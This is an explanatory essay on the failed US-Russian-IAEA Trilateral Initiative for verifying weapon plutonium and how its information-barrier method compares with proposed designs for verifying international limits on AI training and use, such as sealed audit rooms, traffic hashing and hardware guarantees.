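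The two governments' other decisions in 2002 suggest that they had little interest in new inspections. The treaty they concluded that year to reduce deployed strategic warheads contained no explicit verification provisions and relied on those of an older treaty (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). If they were content with that arrangement, they had little reason to open their plutonium stores to an international agency.

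The Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, the US–Russian disposal deal of 2000, also drew attention away from the initiative. Shea writes that a different American team negotiated the agreement and that the IAEA first heard of it when the talks were almost over. Chalmers describes it as a replacement for the initiative. It was a poor one, since it did not cover plutonium in classified form and left the IAEA's role for later talks. By 2015 neither state had concluded verification arrangements with the agency, and in 2016 Russia suspended its participation, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States. Still, the two governments were more interested in disposal. On the day they closed the initiative, Abraham and the Russian atomic energy minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, praised another bilateral expert group, on faster disposal, for finishing its report three months early.

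Technical disputes probably mattered mostly because they took time. Shea mentions "highly arcane" differences between the Americans and Russians that slowed the work, and Mayhew and colleagues list authentication and irreversibility as constraints, along with lost political momentum. If the parties had finished in 2000, they could have presented an agreement to governments that still wanted one. By 2009 there was a working machine, the AVNG, and in 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty with its own inspections of deployed weapons. They did not return to the initiative even then, which suggests that settling the engineering in 2002 would not have been enough to save it.

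Because the initiative was a feasibility study, the two states could drop it without withdrawing from a treaty or explaining a broken commitment. Mayhew argues that this status may have helped the initiative get resources at first but made it too easy to abandon once interest faded. It does not explain why the governments wanted to stop.

Most of this history comes from people on the IAEA's side. Shea ran the agency's office for the initiative, and Rockwood, who worked on its legal framework, is a coauthor of the 2026 review. Mayhew interviewed both for the 2021 account. They know the work better than almost anyone, but they had reason to see it as nearly finished and to blame the politicians. The American and Russian ministers' joint statement gave no reason for stopping except that the task was complete, so their governments' internal reasoning is much less clear than the change in policy.

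### Attempts to build on it

In 2008 Shea proposed two ways to revive the initiative. The three parties could resume it as a study, which would be easy to accept but might become "a perpetual experiment". Or one or both states could negotiate agreements within a few months and begin submitting material in stages. Shea suggested the agreements might run for a fixed period, to give the parties a way out. A fixed period would have made the agreements easier to sign but weakened the promise that submitted material could never return to weapons.

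Seven years later, in *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament* (2015), Rockwood and Shea offered a framework that any state with nuclear weapons could use, including those outside the NPT. They based it on the earlier technical and legal work. In *Nuclear Disarmament* (2015), they argued that the model agreement could still serve as the basis for new agreements with the IAEA.

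No state has taken up the offer, and the Trilateral Initiative remains closed. Other groups have continued research on the same problem. From 2007 to 2015 Britain and Norway studied how a country without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. They built an information barrier and tested it in a laboratory on samples of weapons-usable material, but Chalmers reports that the participants still saw a need for "major development". The two countries then worked with the United States and Sweden until 2019. A larger partnership of states with and without nuclear weapons has studied verification since 2014.

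These projects have produced exercises and equipment, but no agreement to inspect American or Russian weapon plutonium. Mayhew and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals had expired without a replacement. They expect a United Nations group of scientific and technical experts on disarmament verification to begin work in 2027.

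## Applying the method to AI computing and models

Few people who write about AI verification cite the Trilateral Initiative by name. Naci Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) comes closest, naming two nuclear information barriers, CIVET and TRIS, as precedents for its audit room. CIVET used simple hardware and jointly developed software to analyze detector readings from warheads, and gave inspectors only a go or no-go result. The AVNG used the same technique, but the paper mentions neither the initiative nor its draft agreement.

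Other papers draw on different parts of arms control. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) cites programs for monitoring nuclear tests. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties but does not name the initiative. An article in Lawfare describes a method similar to the initiative's but based on computer science. One party runs agreed code on its private data and shows the other only the result, with proof that it used the right code and data.

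The precedent people usually cite for verifying AI is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* (2026), the policy researcher Tim Fist describes an X-ray scanner that checked rail cars leaving a Soviet missile factory. The scanner could measure a missile's diameter but not reveal the secret parts of its design, so it needed no information barrier. The Trilateral experts looked for an equally crude instrument for plutonium and found none. An auditor re-running an AI computation would also have to handle the secret itself, so the initiative is a closer precedent than the treaty.

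### Matching the steps

| Step | Trilateral Initiative | AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Sealed container of plutonium | Declared training run, or a model in use |
| Attribute | Plutonium mass above a threshold | Computing below an agreed limit, or use of approved models only |
| Evidence | Neutrons and gamma rays | Recorded data traffic, which auditors re-run |
| Barrier | Shielded room with detectors and computers | Sealed audit room in the data center |
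| Answer | Red or green lamps | Short signed verdict |

A limit on computing is the easiest attribute to picture. Take an invented cluster of 10,000 chips, each averaging $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second for 30 days, or about $2.6\times10^{6}$ seconds. The total is

$$10^{4}\times 4\times10^{14}\times 2.6\times10^{6}\approx 10^{25}$$

operations. If the agreed limit were $10^{26}$, the inspector would learn that the run was below the limit, but not the total, the number of chips or the length of the run.

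The AVNG's mass test required a host to show at least a minimum amount of plutonium, so hiding some could only hurt the host. This test instead sets a maximum on computing, so a host can help itself pass by hiding some. An AI inspector therefore needs to know that the evidence is complete, which the AVNG's inspectors did not need to know.

Cankaya also doubts that totals are worth checking on their own, because they show little about whether a host has trained a forbidden kind of model or used a permitted one for a forbidden purpose. The paper's sample rules include reporting every model to an independent body and approving models before use. Checking such rules requires evidence about individual computations.

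### Cankaya's audit room

Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the host is a government working with all its companies to break the rules unnoticed and the inspector is a rival government that wants to steal the model weights.

The first step is to record the data moving in and out of the host's AI chips. The host groups the chips into enclosed units, some as small as a few hundred chips, and all data enters or leaves through monitored cables. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, sends a copy of the light in a cable to a device that computes hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data itself. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the host keeps the data and a manifest stating what each stretch of traffic was.

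The hashing device operates on the inspector's behalf, so the host needs to know that it sends out only hashes. A second splitter gives the host a copy of the outgoing signal, which the host compares with hashes it has computed itself. The host also converts the signal from light to electricity and back, and can send it on at random times, to remove any message hidden in the light or its timing. Another splitter lets the inspector confirm that the host forwarded the hashes unchanged.

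The inspector can later choose hashes at random and demand an audit. The host must then bring the matching data into the audit room, an isolated group of computers in its own data center that might fill only three server racks. The audit has four steps:

1. The computers hash the data again and compare the results with the hashes the inspector already holds. If the data is missing or does not match, the host has failed.
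2. They re-run the declared computation, with the model weights inside the room, and compare the result with the recorded output.
3. Software judges whether the computation followed the rules, for example whether the model was on the approved list.
4. The computers compare their conclusions and release a short signed verdict only if they agree.

At least three sets of computers re-run the model in parallel: one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one from a third party. Re-running a large model takes powerful chips that are too complex for even their owner to trust fully. Cankaya therefore puts a small, simple computer in charge of them. It gives the chips the inputs but withholds the recorded output, so a compromised chip cannot copy it.

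As with plutonium containers, 300 random audits that find no violations rule out a violation rate above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, provided the audits detect every violation they examine. That assumption is much safer for the second step, where re-running a computation gives a definite match or mismatch, than for the third, where deciding whether a conversation helped someone plan a cyberattack takes judgment. If the software detected only half the violations, 300 clean audits would rule out only a rate above about 2 percent.

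In Cankaya's reference case, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day, so even 1 percent is 170 million requests. Random audits are good for exposing a large hidden program, since a host must pass every audit to stay undetected, but poor for finding a single dangerous request.

Cankaya's backup plan would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a host prove a statement about secret data without revealing it. One existing system takes 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out a violation rate above 0.028 percent. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips round decimal numbers at every step. Nobody has yet built an efficient proof that reproduces the rounding exactly.

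### A shared data center and other designs

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a large Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, instead proposes building a shared data center, verified by both sides, to run the computations that need secret data. Ordinary data centers would have narrow-purpose verification hardware installed. Harack, Trager and colleagues think that, with a serious effort, this scheme could verify rules on AI development and use in data centers within a few years, but that these rules can't be verified today.

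The two designs differ partly in where a leak could happen. Cankaya's design keeps the weights in the host's own buildings, but every monitored data center needs its own room, and the host has to guard each room against the inspector's equipment. With a shared facility, the host has only one place to guard, but it must send data there that would otherwise stay in its own buildings. The Trilateral parties came closer to Cankaya's design when they put the AVNG in the host's facility. Cankaya also wants equipment that the parties can install in weeks or months, so the design uses mostly parts that companies already sell.

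Some researchers would put the check on the chip itself. *Part III* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor that can prove how the chips have been used. If rival blocs could not agree on one design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed. Inspectors would also examine a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 devices had been altered, sampling one in every thousand devices produced would give a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of them.

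*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses an AI model as the auditor. The model reads private files inside a protected part of a processor and answers the inspector's true-or-false questions. Capping the number of questions limits the leak to about 80 bits per session, which is only enough to spell out about ten characters of text but far more than the AVNG's lamps would reveal. The scheme also depends on a commercial chip's built-in protection, which Cankaya thinks rival governments are unlikely to trust.

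Engineers have begun testing some of these parts. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot that records traffic and re-runs computations on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Johnston and Warner recommended this kind of early hostile testing for nuclear equipment.

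### Where plutonium and computation differ

Plutonium keeps emitting neutrons and gamma rays whether or not its owner cooperates, but a computation emits nothing once it has finished. While it runs, power use and chip activity give some clues, though these are much less specific than a gamma-ray peak. Janet Egan, another guest in the Center for Humane Technology interview, says that in early research, such signals can be used to tell training from ordinary use.

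Auditors can, however, repeat a computation if they have the inputs, which gives them a more exact test than any of the AVNG's attribute checks. But the same model can produce slightly different numbers on different machines, because rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) reproduced outputs exactly across several types of Nvidia chip by simulating that order in software. This works if the host records details such as the software version and how many requests the chip processed together.

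That result applies to models in use. Training is harder to audit because far more data moves between the chips. The inspector must either enclose the whole training cluster or monitor its very fast internal links.

Re-running also cannot detect traffic that bypassed the recorder. A host might send data out through radio signals or the power supply. Cankaya would use shielding, filters and jamming to hold such channels below kilobits per second, since blocking them completely is much harder. One kilobit per second is about 11 megabytes a day, which is far too little to move a large model but enough for more than a million words of text.

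Undeclared data centers are a bigger gap. The initiative verified only what states chose to submit, so it could leave hidden plutonium to other agreements. A limit on AI, however, means little if the host can do the forbidden work elsewhere. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of Cankaya's proposal, objected that the scheme fails if a government can build data centers without the inspector knowing. The reply conceded the point but treated the problem as out of scope and more political than technical.

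Inspectors would therefore need to account for the chips as well as audit the computations. Fist estimates that Nvidia designs about 90 percent of the world's AI chips and that one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of those. This concentration could make new chips easier to count. MIRI, where Cankaya works, suggests in its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods that inspectors could visit data centers to count chips and check them for tampering. Chips already sold are harder to account for, and Egan says there is probably a lot of computing power that nobody tracks. The job would be harder still if developers could spread training across many small sites without losing much efficiency, which Harack and colleagues assume to keep their conclusions cautious.

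Weights also differ from plutonium because anyone with access can copy and distribute them without the physical constraints on fissile material, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. The initiative's rule against withdrawing submitted material would not have the same force for weights, because a state could place a model under permanent monitoring and keep a copy elsewhere. Chips are better to monitor, since a copied model still needs them to run.

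Copying also makes a leak more damaging, though the audit verdicts would be a slow way to steal a model. A model with 13 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains about 208 billion bits. An inspector who learned one bit from each of 300 audits a day would need almost two million years to collect them. The greater danger is a hidden channel out of the audit room, where the inspector's own computers handle the weights. Cankaya warns that leaks of even a few bits from this room could matter, because it also holds customer data and training data.

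The AVNG's engineers struggled to authenticate computers far simpler than modern AI hardware. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, and that such changes are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya says arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

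Cankaya's design avoids shared electronics. The AVNG was a single machine that both sides had to trust. In the audit room, each side brings a computer it trusts, and both sides must trust only simple parts without software, such as glass splitters. This avoids much of the argument over who inspects the equipment last. However, the host has to accept more than it did with the AVNG, because it must let a rival's computer process its most valuable secrets and rely on the room to contain that computer. Matching results are also weak evidence if both computers have the same flaw.

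They may also disagree because of an ordinary fault. A deliberate disagreement could leak one bit to the inspector, so the parties would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate. A host can pass off cheating as malfunction if the limit is too high, and the agreement could collapse over a software bug if it is too low.

NIPP, an American defense think tank, rejects the arms control comparison more broadly. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so treating it as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a category error. The initiative is less open to this criticism than most arms control, since it tested narrow claims about a material that also has a civilian use as fuel. But the objection does apply to choosing which claims about AI to verify. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors may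 have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which the initiative's measurements did not require.

They also expect AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months, so the inspection rules would need to be revised constantly. A threshold of 2 kilograms of plutonium means the same thing decades later, whereas better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. Cankaya's audit room can run new software as the rules change, but this flexibility gives up the protection of the AVNG's fixed thresholds. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to approve each new question and to limit what the answers reveal in combination.

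### When better monitoring reveals more

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that progress in monitoring can make this problem worse. Daley's example is a US-China agreement to declare and monitor any training run above a set size. The analytical tools that help an inspector find a hidden run can also extract unrelated secrets from the compliance reports. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power use and hiring records, the reports might show when the laboratory will finish its next model.

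Cankaya's hashes conceal what the data center is computing, but unless the parties add filler traffic, the number arriving each day would give the inspector some idea of how busy it is. Inspectors could also keep the records and analyze them years later with better AI, so a host has to consider what a future system might infer from them.

Daley expects a feedback loop. A host that fears such inferences will provide less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which are more intrusive and renew the host's original fear. A better monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Daley does not show that the loop has to end this way, and a host might accept more monitoring if it gained enough from watching its rival.

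Daley proposes "filterability" as the remedy. The parties should be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what the inspector collected, kept and passed on. The AVNG's information barrier did part of this for a single measurement. Daley would extend the requirement to the whole monitoring system and have technical experts test how much information it leaks when inspectors repeat their questions and combine the answers with other data.

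Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks. This research is useful evidence that designers can test for leaks before anyone installs a system. Daley cautions that it does not show that a whole monitoring regime could withstand a hostile state. Daley also cautions that no safeguard inside a data center can limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.
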